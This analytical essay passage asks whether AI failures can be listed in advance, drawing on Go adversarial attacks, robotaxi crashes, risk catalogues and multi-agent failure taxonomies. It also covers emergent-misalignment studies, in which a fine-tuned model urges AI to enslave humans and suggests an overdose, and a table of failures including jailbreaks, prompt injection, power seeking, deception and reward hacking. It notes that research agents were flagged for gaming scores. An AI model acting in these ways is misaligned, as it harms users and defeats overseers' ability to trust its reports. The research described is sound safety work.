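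A largely overlapping team then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The first was training on hand-made examples of ring positions, which KataGo's developer had already begun. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual design.

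Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers for each defence. The table gives the attackers' win rates and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, the project's plain-language summary. A program plays better when it examines more positions, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 positions per move.

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
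|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
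| The same | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer program | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender.

KataGo's failure rate depended on its opponent, even though the task never changed. The rate was unreliable because an opponent could study the program and adapt. An unknown mix of uses can't be the reason, since KataGo only plays Go. IDx-DR's trial result is less vulnerable to this kind of adaptation because a retina doesn't change in response to the software that reads it.

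The list of kinds of failure did better than the failure rate. The known failures fall into only three broad kinds: passing early, losing a ring, and the "gift", in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. But knowing about a kind was not enough to stop it. KataGo trained on some versions of the ring attack and still lost to others, even though humans find them much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

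Nobody knows whether there is a fourth kind. Wang and colleagues were sure before they started that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game with roughly 10^172 possible positions, but they could not say where the weak spots were.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

A self-driving taxi also has one task, and its only outputs are steering, braking and acceleration. Unlike a Go program, it works among people who can break the rules.

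On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal. She passed in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the taxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieces together the next few seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned:

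- She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at once would have avoided the collision, but the taxi sped up slightly.
- It hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped with her underneath.
- The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again to pull over.
- It dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped for good. It stopped because the software registered a spinning wheel, and it never recognised that a person was trapped.

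Cruise had designed the pullover as a safety measure, to get a damaged car out of traffic. The consultants who examined the crash identified no hardware or software failure. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

The evidence doesn't quite establish that Cruise's hazard analysis missed this sequence. Koopman quotes staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but those remarks don't show whether an engineer had ever written the scenario down. The investigators' report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator excludes the company's safety processes from its scope.

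Cruise could have prevented the dragging without predicting the whole sequence of events. In his second paper on the crash, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman notes that the taxi would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. The staff connected within about five seconds, when the taxi was already pulling over. A rule to wait for confirmation works whether another car, a bicycle or a fall put the person under the taxi. No amount of test driving would cover every sequence of events on the road, but a hazard table can cover all the sequences that end this way with a single entry, "someone may be under the car".

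An earlier crash is even weaker evidence that such failures are impossible to list. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Fortune (2019) quotes investigators as finding that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". People cross roads in the wrong place every day, so this omission was closer to negligence than to a limit on foresight. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US transport safety board (NTSB), says that Uber did not adequately manage the "anticipated" risk from its system's limitations. The board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

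A robotaxi may also not be very narrow, because city streets put it in so many different settings. Someone who blames breadth for the difficulty could fairly cite the Cruise crash as evidence for their view, but they couldn't cite Go.

### Does a fixed type of output help?

One reply is that a narrow system is still limited by what it can produce. People may find new uses for it, and it may fail in surprising ways, but a Go program can only lose at Go and a molecule generator can only propose molecules. A general assistant has no such limit. If this is right, engineers can bound a narrow system's failures by its possible outputs even when they can't list its uses.

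The reply works very well for Go. The early pass, the ring and the gift all result in a lost game, so a hazard table for KataGo needs only one row to cover every attack, including those nobody has discovered yet. That row also caps the severity, as long as nobody has staked anything important on the game.

It works partly for the taxi. The car can move when it should stay still, as in the dragging, stay still when it should move, or go at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction. This list is too coarse to show which sensor an engineer should improve, but it is enough to suggest the rule about waiting. The car's weight and speed limit the harm from one crash, but they do less to limit the total harm, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after the dragging.

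The reply fails for the molecule generator, because each of the 40,000 molecules was a success by the scoring the company had chosen. Face recognition at Radio City also worked correctly, since the woman at the door was the lawyer on the list. A fixed output type limits how a system can malfunction, but neither system malfunctioned. The harm comes from what someone does with a correct output, which the output type doesn't limit.

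A fixed type of output doesn't limit the severity of harm either. Go programs and biological tools both have one, but a lost game of Go harms nobody, while GovAI worries that some biological tools could make attacks deadlier. Severity depends on what happens to the output next. A molecular design does nothing until somebody can make the molecule. This is also why the Frontier Model Forum worries about agents, which can carry a tool's output straight into the next step of the work, even though that output may be as narrow as before.

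The reply has another weakness. A language model without tools also has a fixed type of output, text, but text can express almost anything, including a molecule, a Go move, a computer program or a letter to a bank. A fixed output type therefore offers protection only to the extent that it limits what the system can express.

Listing the *kinds* of failure is still harder for a general system than for a narrow one. A toxicologist and an arms-control specialist could probably work through the main misuses of a molecule generator in an afternoon, and the Swiss invitation more or less got the company to do so. RAND and its partner could rate 57 biological tools because each had a function they could describe. For a general assistant, somebody would first have to work out which specialists to consult, and could never be sure of having included the right one. Breadth makes the list much longer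 and harder to check, but narrowness never guaranteed a complete list, or a stable failure rate once an opponent could adapt. It limited severity only where little depended on the output.

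## The view that failures fall into a few recurring families

Some researchers think the bad answers of general-purpose models may come from a small number of mechanisms, even though nobody can list everything people will ask or every bad answer a model will give. Similarly, KataGo's known losses come down to three kinds of mistake, and the single hazard "someone may be under the car" covers any number of different crashes. If a model invents a court case for one user and a drug dose for another, the subjects are unrelated, but both times it may have produced plausible text because it lacked the facts. If most failures are like this, developers can list the kinds of failure before release, though not every instance.

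A failure family is a group of failure modes that share a mechanism, so a test or repair that works on some members should also work on others that nobody has seen yet. Without this requirement, the claim that failures fall into a few families is too weak to be useful, because anyone can sort all failures into "bad output" and "bad use" and learn nothing. The list of families also has to stop growing at some point, or at least grow much more slowly.

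Even if all this is true, it gives no cap on the rate of failure or on its severity.

### Catalogues of risks

The largest catalogue is a public database at MIT, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). To build it, the researchers searched for published lists of AI risks, followed up the references, and asked experts what they had missed. They then copied out each list's categories and subcategories, keeping the original wording where possible. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the database has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

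To sort the entries, the team took an existing list of six areas of risk from language models and tried it on 100 entries. They changed the headings where entries didn't fit, tried again on another 100, and then sorted the remaining 577 they had at the time. They ended up with seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
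- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains contain 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

The MIT AI Risk Repository's headings have barely changed since its first public version in August 2024, though its number of entries has more than doubled. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports about 770 entries in that first version. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary, covers the update that brought the total to 1,612. It lists among the changes a subdomain for risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other, the only subdomain added in that time.

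The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a much shorter list. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), harmful bias, and easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons.

A catalogue that doubles in size and needs only one new heading looks like good evidence for the families view. It's weaker than it looks, for a few reasons. An entry is a heading from somebody's list, so if a dozen lists include "privacy", the database counts it a dozen times. The later lists may resemble the earlier ones because their authors had read them. And Slattery and colleagues revised their headings until all the relevant entries fitted, so the good fit is partly by design. (They could not sort 13% of the entries, which had too little detail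 or did not describe a risk.)

The individual lists also cover much less than the pooled one. On average they cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% mention risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Some authors surely left things out on purpose, but a company that relied on one typical list would start with most of the subdomains missing.

The bigger problem for the families view is that MIT's domains group risks by the harm they do. One subdomain is "false or misleading information". A model can mislead someone because its training data were wrong, because it guessed, or because it agreed with what the user already believed. These causes probably need different fixes. MIT also classifies risks by cause, but only by whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. The catalogues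 are therefore decent evidence that people worry about a couple of dozen kinds of harm, but they provide little evidence about how many mechanisms produce those harms.

### Sorting transcripts of failures

Researchers get closer to the causes of failure when they examine individual cases. Much of this work is on *multi-agent systems*, in which several language models, often with different roles, exchange messages to complete a task. For example, one might write a program while another tests it.

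*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced the list of failure types that most later studies use. Human experts developed the list from about 150 transcripts. They agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes as 1,642 transcripts from seven software frameworks, sorted into 14 failure modes. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the automatic labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

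The 14 modes fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises. In the first, the system's design is at fault, as when an agent departs from its assigned role or has no rule for when to stop. In the second, the agents fail to coordinate, for instance by ignoring each other's input. In the third, they check the result badly or not at all.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to remove all of these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if every member is competent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion as a reason to work on the system around the model. The conclusion also matters for the families view, because if the types of failure come from how people organise the agents, they should outlast any particular model.

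Pitre, Hou and colleagues (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026) studied debates in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics. The models got 3,543 wrong, and the team analysed the 3,211 of these that had gone beyond one round. They chose six broad categories of failure, used language models to help identify 24 narrower types from the transcripts, and divided some of these types further.

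They then ran a test that people who catalogue failures usually skip. Three people who had not seen the list read each of 200 failed debates and described in their own words what had gone wrong. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fitted one of the broad categories and 93.4% fitted a narrower label.

These figures are high, but the 200 debates were of the same kind as those used to produce the list. A new task or a new kind of system would be a harder test. The narrow labels also fit slightly less well, and those are the ones an engineer would use to decide what to repair.

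### One cause behind many bad answers

A person reading a transcript has to guess at the cause of a failure. Better evidence for a shared mechanism would come from inside the model, and research on *emergent misalignment* provides some.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security hole without mentioning it.

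They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. They classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some of these answers called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a wider set of questions fixed beforehand, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

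They used several controls to find out what had spread:

- Fine-tuning on *secure* code didn't have this effect.
- Fine-tuning on the same insecure code had almost none if the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class.
- A model that they trained to comply with harmful requests complied far more often than the insecure-code model, but it was much less likely to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

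The best guess is that the model had learned something like a character who would harm a user and keep quiet about it, and that it then answered questions about everything else as that character. Neither bad code alone nor a general willingness to go along with anything was the cause.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside a model for the character behind its misaligned answers. They used a second network to split the model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called *features*, and compared these before and after fine-tuning. The feature that mattered most for misalignment was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Fine-tuning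 a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found something similar in an open model from Alibaba. They identified a pattern of activity in one misaligned copy of the model. When they removed that pattern from other copies fine-tuned on different data, misaligned answers became much rarer.

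I think this is the best evidence for the view, because which failures belong to the family doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. Changing one internal pattern affects answers about medicine, money and world domination, which look like separate problems in a catalogue.

This is only one family, and researchers produced it by deliberately training on bad examples. Invented citations may have no such simple cause. No one published a description of this family until February 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. A shared cause also has a drawback, because if a small flaw in the training data can spoil answers in every field at once, failures in different uses will tend to occur together.

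### Treating ten failures one at a time

If failures come in families, the work of preventing them should grow with the number of families rather than the number of uses. A developer could address one family at a time, and being unable to list all the uses would matter much less.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come close to trying this. They chose ten failures for which public tests existed:

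| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what it has internally marked as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
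| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and read the scores. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the team threw out any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

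All ten failures became less common. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. It also mostly held up in longer conversations that an automated auditor had designed to provoke bad behaviour.

This carry-over fits the view that the failures form real families, but it depended on variety in training. The jailbreak tests, for example, disguised harmful requests in three different ways, and Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test did not generalise. Someone therefore needs a fairly varied sample of a family's failures before they can repair it.

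The failures also became rarer but did not disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly by scoring the same model again and hoping for a better score by chance, and none of these is among the methods they report.

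The optimistic reading for the families view is that a failure is cheap to reduce once people can describe and measure it, since the agents cost about $4 an hour to run. But two things make it hard to address the families one by one.

One difficulty is that failures interact. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can make another worse, and ten failures already make 45 pairs to check. In a further experiment, they addressed this by treating all ten together. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and they rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten. After about 60 hours, the result scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Judging by the audit, treating ten failures together seems workable.

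The method also needs a test to work against. Some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training a model to forecast such failures, but nobody has yet shown that this works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that much alignment research is hard to check, so automated work on it could look convincing and still contain errors that everyone misses. A developer who had successfully treated ten families of failures would have good evidence about those ten, but not about whether other families exist.

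### Do the labels absorb anything?

Critics can say that the number of families stays small because the labels are broad enough to cover very different failures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness", as covering systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". This fits the retinal software's missed patients, KataGo's lost rings, the Cruise taxi's misread collision, and a chatbot that miscounts the objects in a picture, and it would fit almost any new malfunction. Another subdomain includes both malicious software and chemical weapons, although a safeguard against the first may do nothing about the second.

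Narrower labels also get stretched to cover new cases. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents that were supposed to reach a consensus anchored on a midpoint. It reports that the case does not fit neatly into any of the 14 types from Cemri and colleagues, and picks number 2.4 as the closest, describing that type as agents arriving at different interpretations of the same target. But in the copy of the list in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), number 2.4 is an agent failing to share relevant information. Someone counting cases by number would count both as the same failure and conclude that the old list still covers everything.

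Something similar happens when people match one catalogue to another. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's catalogue, lists two related risks for hallucination. NIST's "confabulation" is much the same thing, but "overreliance", from the security group OWASP, is something the *user* does. A company that had tested for hallucination would be wrong to cross off overreliance on that basis.

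People also agree less as the labels get more specific. In the study by Pitre and colleagues, human coders' labels overlapped by 0.82 on the broad categories and 0.73 on the narrow types, where 1 would mean identical sets of labels. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that AI judges could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even with the same definitions and inputs. Slattery and colleagues used one coder per entry and have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way.

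People who hold the view can answer part of this well by giving up the vague headings and judging each remaining label by whether a repair for one failure helps with others under the same label. "Lack of capability or robustness" would not pass, because no single repair helps with both retinas and Go. "Jailbreaks" does fairly well, because training against several disguises also helped on a test that the agents hadn't worked on. The toxic persona feature does better still. This leaves far fewer proven families than the catalogues suggest, but knowing that a failure belongs to one of them would help people repair it.

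The list of 14 failure types may not be complete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that act for different people and keep private information from each other. Some of the failures it lists match none of the 14 types, because they arise only when agents have separate owners or private information. It also leaves out some of the 14, such as losing the shared conversation history.

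The reply is that the new failures came with a new arrangement, and whoever sets up the arrangement knows about it. They can look for new families of failure whenever they give a model new powers or something new to interact with, and otherwise rely on the old list. I find this reasonable for a company that runs its own agents. It helps the original developer less, because other people decide what to connect the model to, often after release.

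People who write catalogues tend not to claim completeness. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, offer theirs as a checklist to make oversights less likely. They warn that neither it nor anything derived from it is exhaustive, and that some of its categories overlap. Such a checklist can be very useful, but it can't show what share of the types is still missing or whether it would have matched later events.

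### Where, how often and how badly

Even if the list were complete, an assessor who knows that a model hallucinates would still have to work out whether this matters. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, point out that a false summary of a film review may do little harm while a false summary of a contract could do a lot. Like Khlaaf, they complain that catalogues give almost no guidance on which risks are relevant to a given use. The MIT database doesn't record how likely or severe its risks are, which Slattery and colleagues list among its limitations.

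The same types of failure occur at different rates in different set-ups. *Ask Your Advisor* applied the 14 types to agents that can consult a stronger model. In some arrangements, the agents often ignored advice on a set of software repair tasks, but they did so much less often on another benchmark. *MAESTRO* found that patterns of failure differed between models. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

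An error from a known family doesn't always lead to failure, either. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that reached the right answer, without telling the labelling model how they had ended, and 91.2% contained at least one error. The table shows how common some types were in successful and failed debates:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
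| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Someone who only counted reasoning errors could not have told the good debates from the bad ones.

But the same table supports the families view, since two of the types do separate success from failure, and a designer who knows that can watch for them. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple early-warning program on 304 debates. The program doesn't read the messages but uses signs such as how often agents changed their answers. They report that it catches a very high share of certain errors before the final answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* suggests that a designer can predict which types a system is most prone to from its specification, though only at the coarse level of the paper's experiment.

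The families therefore give an assessor something definite to measure, but the assessor has to repeat the measurements for each set-up. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest a way to avoid some of this repetition. A model's own tendencies, such as how often it hallucinates, carry over from one use to the next, so the people who know the model best can assess them once and others can reuse the results. The assessor of a particular product would then only have to add the risks that come from its use, users and data.

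A list of families helps least with severity. An invented dose on a prescription could kill someone. A hospital can require a pharmacist to check every dose, and this works whether the model invented the number, misread it, or copied it from a document that an attacker had altered. The hospital can write that rule without knowing the families, because it knows how the dose will be used.

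## The view that capability and agency matter more than breadth

The pharmacist's check limits how severe failures can be in one use of a model. Some writers would start with the severity of failures in general-purpose AI as a whole. They accept that a broad system fails in more ways than a narrow one, but expect most of the extra failures to be minor. On this view, the severity of the worst failure depends on what the system can do and whether anyone checks its actions before they take effect.

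GPT-2 is a good example for them, because when it failed, the usual result was a bad paragraph that somebody deleted.

To illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose people use an assistant in 1,000 ways, each of which causes £100 of harm a year on average. Doubling the number of uses would add £100,000 a year. If one use also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £10 billion disaster, that adds £10 million a year on average, 100 times as much as the doubling. A developer who wanted to reduce the total should start with that use.

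On this view, a use can be disastrous only if the model is capable enough, or free enough to act, to cause the disaster. A developer can examine the model's capability and its freedom to act without listing its uses. Proponents offer this as a reply to the worry that each new use is another chance of disaster.

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, lists features of AI systems that affect safety. Several influence how much harm a failure can do, such as whether the system has a robotic arm or access to a car's steering, how long it runs without a reset, and whether its operator can halt it. None of these has much to do with how many tasks the system performs. But the survey leaves out deliberate misuse and doesn't fully cover performance, autonomy or generality, so it can't show which of those three matters most.

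Another feature on the list, whether people rely on the system to prevent harm, is a problem for the view. If they do, as they might with software that helps run an energy grid, a failure can be serious even if the system is weak. People will probably use a general-purpose model in more of these roles than a narrow one, so breadth can affect how severe failures are.

### Success plotted against difficulty

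Capability and generality are easier to compare if they are measured separately. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) borrows a way to do this from the psychology of exams. Two students can both score 60%, one by answering all the easy questions correctly and the other by correctly answering a mix of easy and hard ones. Item response theory, a method of scoring exams, distinguishes these students by accounting for each question's difficulty.

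Burden and Hernández-Orallo apply this to AI with the *agent characteristic curve*. The horizontal axis is the difficulty of a task, *h*, and the vertical axis is the system's chance of success at that difficulty:

S(h) = P(success | difficulty = h).

Capability is the area under this curve. The area has an advantage over an average score because adding impossible questions to the test can push the average towards zero but doesn't change the area. In the example that Burden and Hernández-Orallo plot, a simple learning program has an average success rate of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32.

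Generality is the steepness with which the curve falls. This sounds backwards, because a sudden fall looks like a weakness. But the comparison is between systems with about the same area, and for those a curve that falls more steeply must also stay high for longer. The table shows two invented systems, with their chance of success at ten levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Area |
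|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Gradual curve | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 5 |

The two systems are equally capable by this measure, but the steep one is much easier to predict. Someone who knows only a task's difficulty could guess "success" up to level 5 and "failure" above it. If tasks were spread evenly over the levels, these guesses would be right every time for the steep system and 75% of the time for the gradual one.

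The gradual system's failures on easy tasks may not be random, either. Burden and Hernández-Orallo imagine a program that has to find a goal on a grid but succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half, perhaps because the goal was usually there during training. Many of the grids it fails on are easy. They call such a gap a "pocket of problems", and a system with a steep curve has no pockets below the difficulty at which the curve drops. Unexpectedly, this makes a more general system easier to predict than a less general one of equal capability. They write that it is reassuring to know that an assistant will work well for all easy tasks.

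But the steep system does worse on hard tasks. At level 7 it always fails, while the gradual one succeeds about a third of the time. Burden and Hernández-Orallo warn that hard tasks may also be more dangerous, especially if people don't understand them.

### What steepness leaves out

Steepness is different from breadth of use. A pocket calculator has a very steep curve for arithmetic, since it gets every sum right until the numbers no longer fit on the screen, but it is a very narrow product. GPT-2 was broad but patchy. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture whether a system works in very different areas. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define a general system by breadth, as one that must solve different tasks without a fixed repertoire, and contrast it with a "menu system", which has a fixed list of tasks.

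The result about steep curves therefore doesn't refute the claim that breadth prevents developers from bounding failures in advance. If an assistant had a perfectly steep curve, its developer would know that it could handle every easy request, but not what people would request or what they would do with the answers. The result suggests that some of the trouble people blame on breadth comes from patchy ability, which a broad system needn't have. Whether stronger models have fewer gaps on easy tasks has to be measured. Burden and Hernández-Orallo still expect risk to rise with generality, because safety guarantees take longer to construct for a system that is good at many things.

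They also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the system under test. For the grid, they use one minus the chance that a program moving at random would reach the goal. This works on a small grid, but a program typing at random would almost never translate a menu or prove a theorem, so both tasks would have a difficulty of nearly 1. Difficulty for humans is a poor substitute, because models can fail at tasks that are easy for people and succeed at much harder ones.

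Their last measure, *control*, is about how much a system's behaviour varies. They add pits to the grid, which trap any program that enters them, and define risk as the chance of falling into one. Control on a given grid is

C = H_max − H,

where H is the entropy of the program's likely positions, meaning how spread out and unpredictable they are, and H_max is the highest value that H could take. They average this over the grids on which the program will probably succeed.

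Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, because a program that reaches the goal and seldom strays from its route has fewer chances to step into a pit. They add that consistent behavior only helps if the system has a safe goal. They report no experiments testing this argument. The control score covers only the grids where the program usually succeeds, so a program could consistently walk into the same pit on all the others without lowering its score.

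Control in this sense is not a measure of agency. A system can act for hours without anyone's approval and still be perfectly steady.

### Assessing a system that is better than its assessor

If a chess player could predict every move of a stronger program, she could play those moves herself and be just as strong. Since she isn't, she can't predict them all. Burden and Hernández-Orallo call this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It applies wherever a system is more capable than the person assessing it, even in a domain as narrow as chess.

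They connect this to the kinds of failure an assessor has to worry about. An incompetent system is dangerous because it doesn't do its job, but they class this as a known unknown. As a system becomes more capable, it gets harder to identify the situations it may pass through on the way to a result and the side effects it may cause. On hard tasks, it may find solutions that no person would have thought of.

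The chess player can still run the program and watch it, which is how researchers found that the Go program KataGo loses rings of stones. She can also predict that it will probably beat her, measure how often it fails without predicting any single move, and limit the severity of failures by restricting what the program is connected to. But she can't list every route the program might take, so capability alone can leave gaps in a list of the *kinds* of failure, even for a narrow system.

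She can also be confident that the program will only play chess. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses the same example to separate capability from breadth. He distinguishes a system's scope (the domains it works in), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (its actual outputs). A narrow system can produce surprising results, but its scope and behaviour are generally predictable. For a general-purpose system, all three can be surprising.

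### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre is a physics professor who argues that nobody should now build AI that is autonomous, general and better than people at nearly all intellectual work. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems with high levels of three properties at once: autonomy, generality and intelligence. These are close to what other writers call agency, breadth and capability. His examples show what happens when one or two are missing:

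| High in | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A program that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | A small language model |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo, a Go program |
| Autonomy and generality | A trustworthy personal assistant with limited abilities |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car |
| Generality and intelligence | A highly capable general system that mostly can't act by itself |
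| All three | "Full" artificial general intelligence, which Aguirre called theoretical in 2025 |

He considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. Those with two are more useful but riskier, and need serious effort to manage. For systems with all three, he proposes *strict liability*, under which developers pay for the harm a system does even if nobody was careless. Owners of wild animals are already liable in this way. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they had sufficient guarantees of its safety, would be liable only for harm that was their fault.

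The combination matters because each property removes a limit on the others. A brilliant Go program can only play Go. A brilliant adviser on every subject can propose a terrible plan, but a person has to carry it out and may notice what is wrong with it. If the adviser can also act, it may carry out the plan before anyone has read it, in a field where nobody thought to put a safeguard. Generality is necessary in this account because it determines how many fields the other two properties can do damage in, so citing Aguirre to show that breadth is harmless misreads him.

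Agency also affects how often things go wrong. Aguirre points out that each step of a 20-step task has to be about 97% reliable for the whole task to succeed even half the time. (At 97%, it succeeds 54% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them.) A person who approves each step will catch some of the errors, whereas a system working alone can make a mistake in the first step and base the next 19 on it.

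Aguirre makes an exception for expert virology systems, which he thinks should probably face stricter regulation even if they are narrow and passive. This exception is awkward for the account, but it fits GovAI's worry about specialised biological tools. A person who misuses such a tool supplies the agency it lacks, and can take its output to other tools for whatever it can't do. The account therefore works better for systems that get out of control than for systems that people misuse.

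Capability, generality and autonomy are also hard to separate. Aguirre says that pushing very hard on any one of them tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developers already turn language models into agents by wrapping other software around them. If a company releases a capable, general but passive model, its customers may make it autonomous within a week.

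Aguirre supports these claims with reasoning and examples in an essay advocating a policy. He doesn't compare accident records for systems with one, two and three of the properties, so how sharply risk rises when a system has all three is still a judgement.

### Watching for a few dangerous capabilities

Developers of the most advanced models act on part of this view. They test for a short list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, rather than trying to assess every use. They use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in their safety frameworks.

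Ziosi and colleagues find that companies focus on similar risk areas but apply thresholds differently. In the 2025 frameworks they cite, Meta uses thresholds as tripwires that lead to outcomes such as "do not release" or "stop development". Anthropic and OpenAI use something more like a ladder, where each threshold brings in specific safety and security standards.

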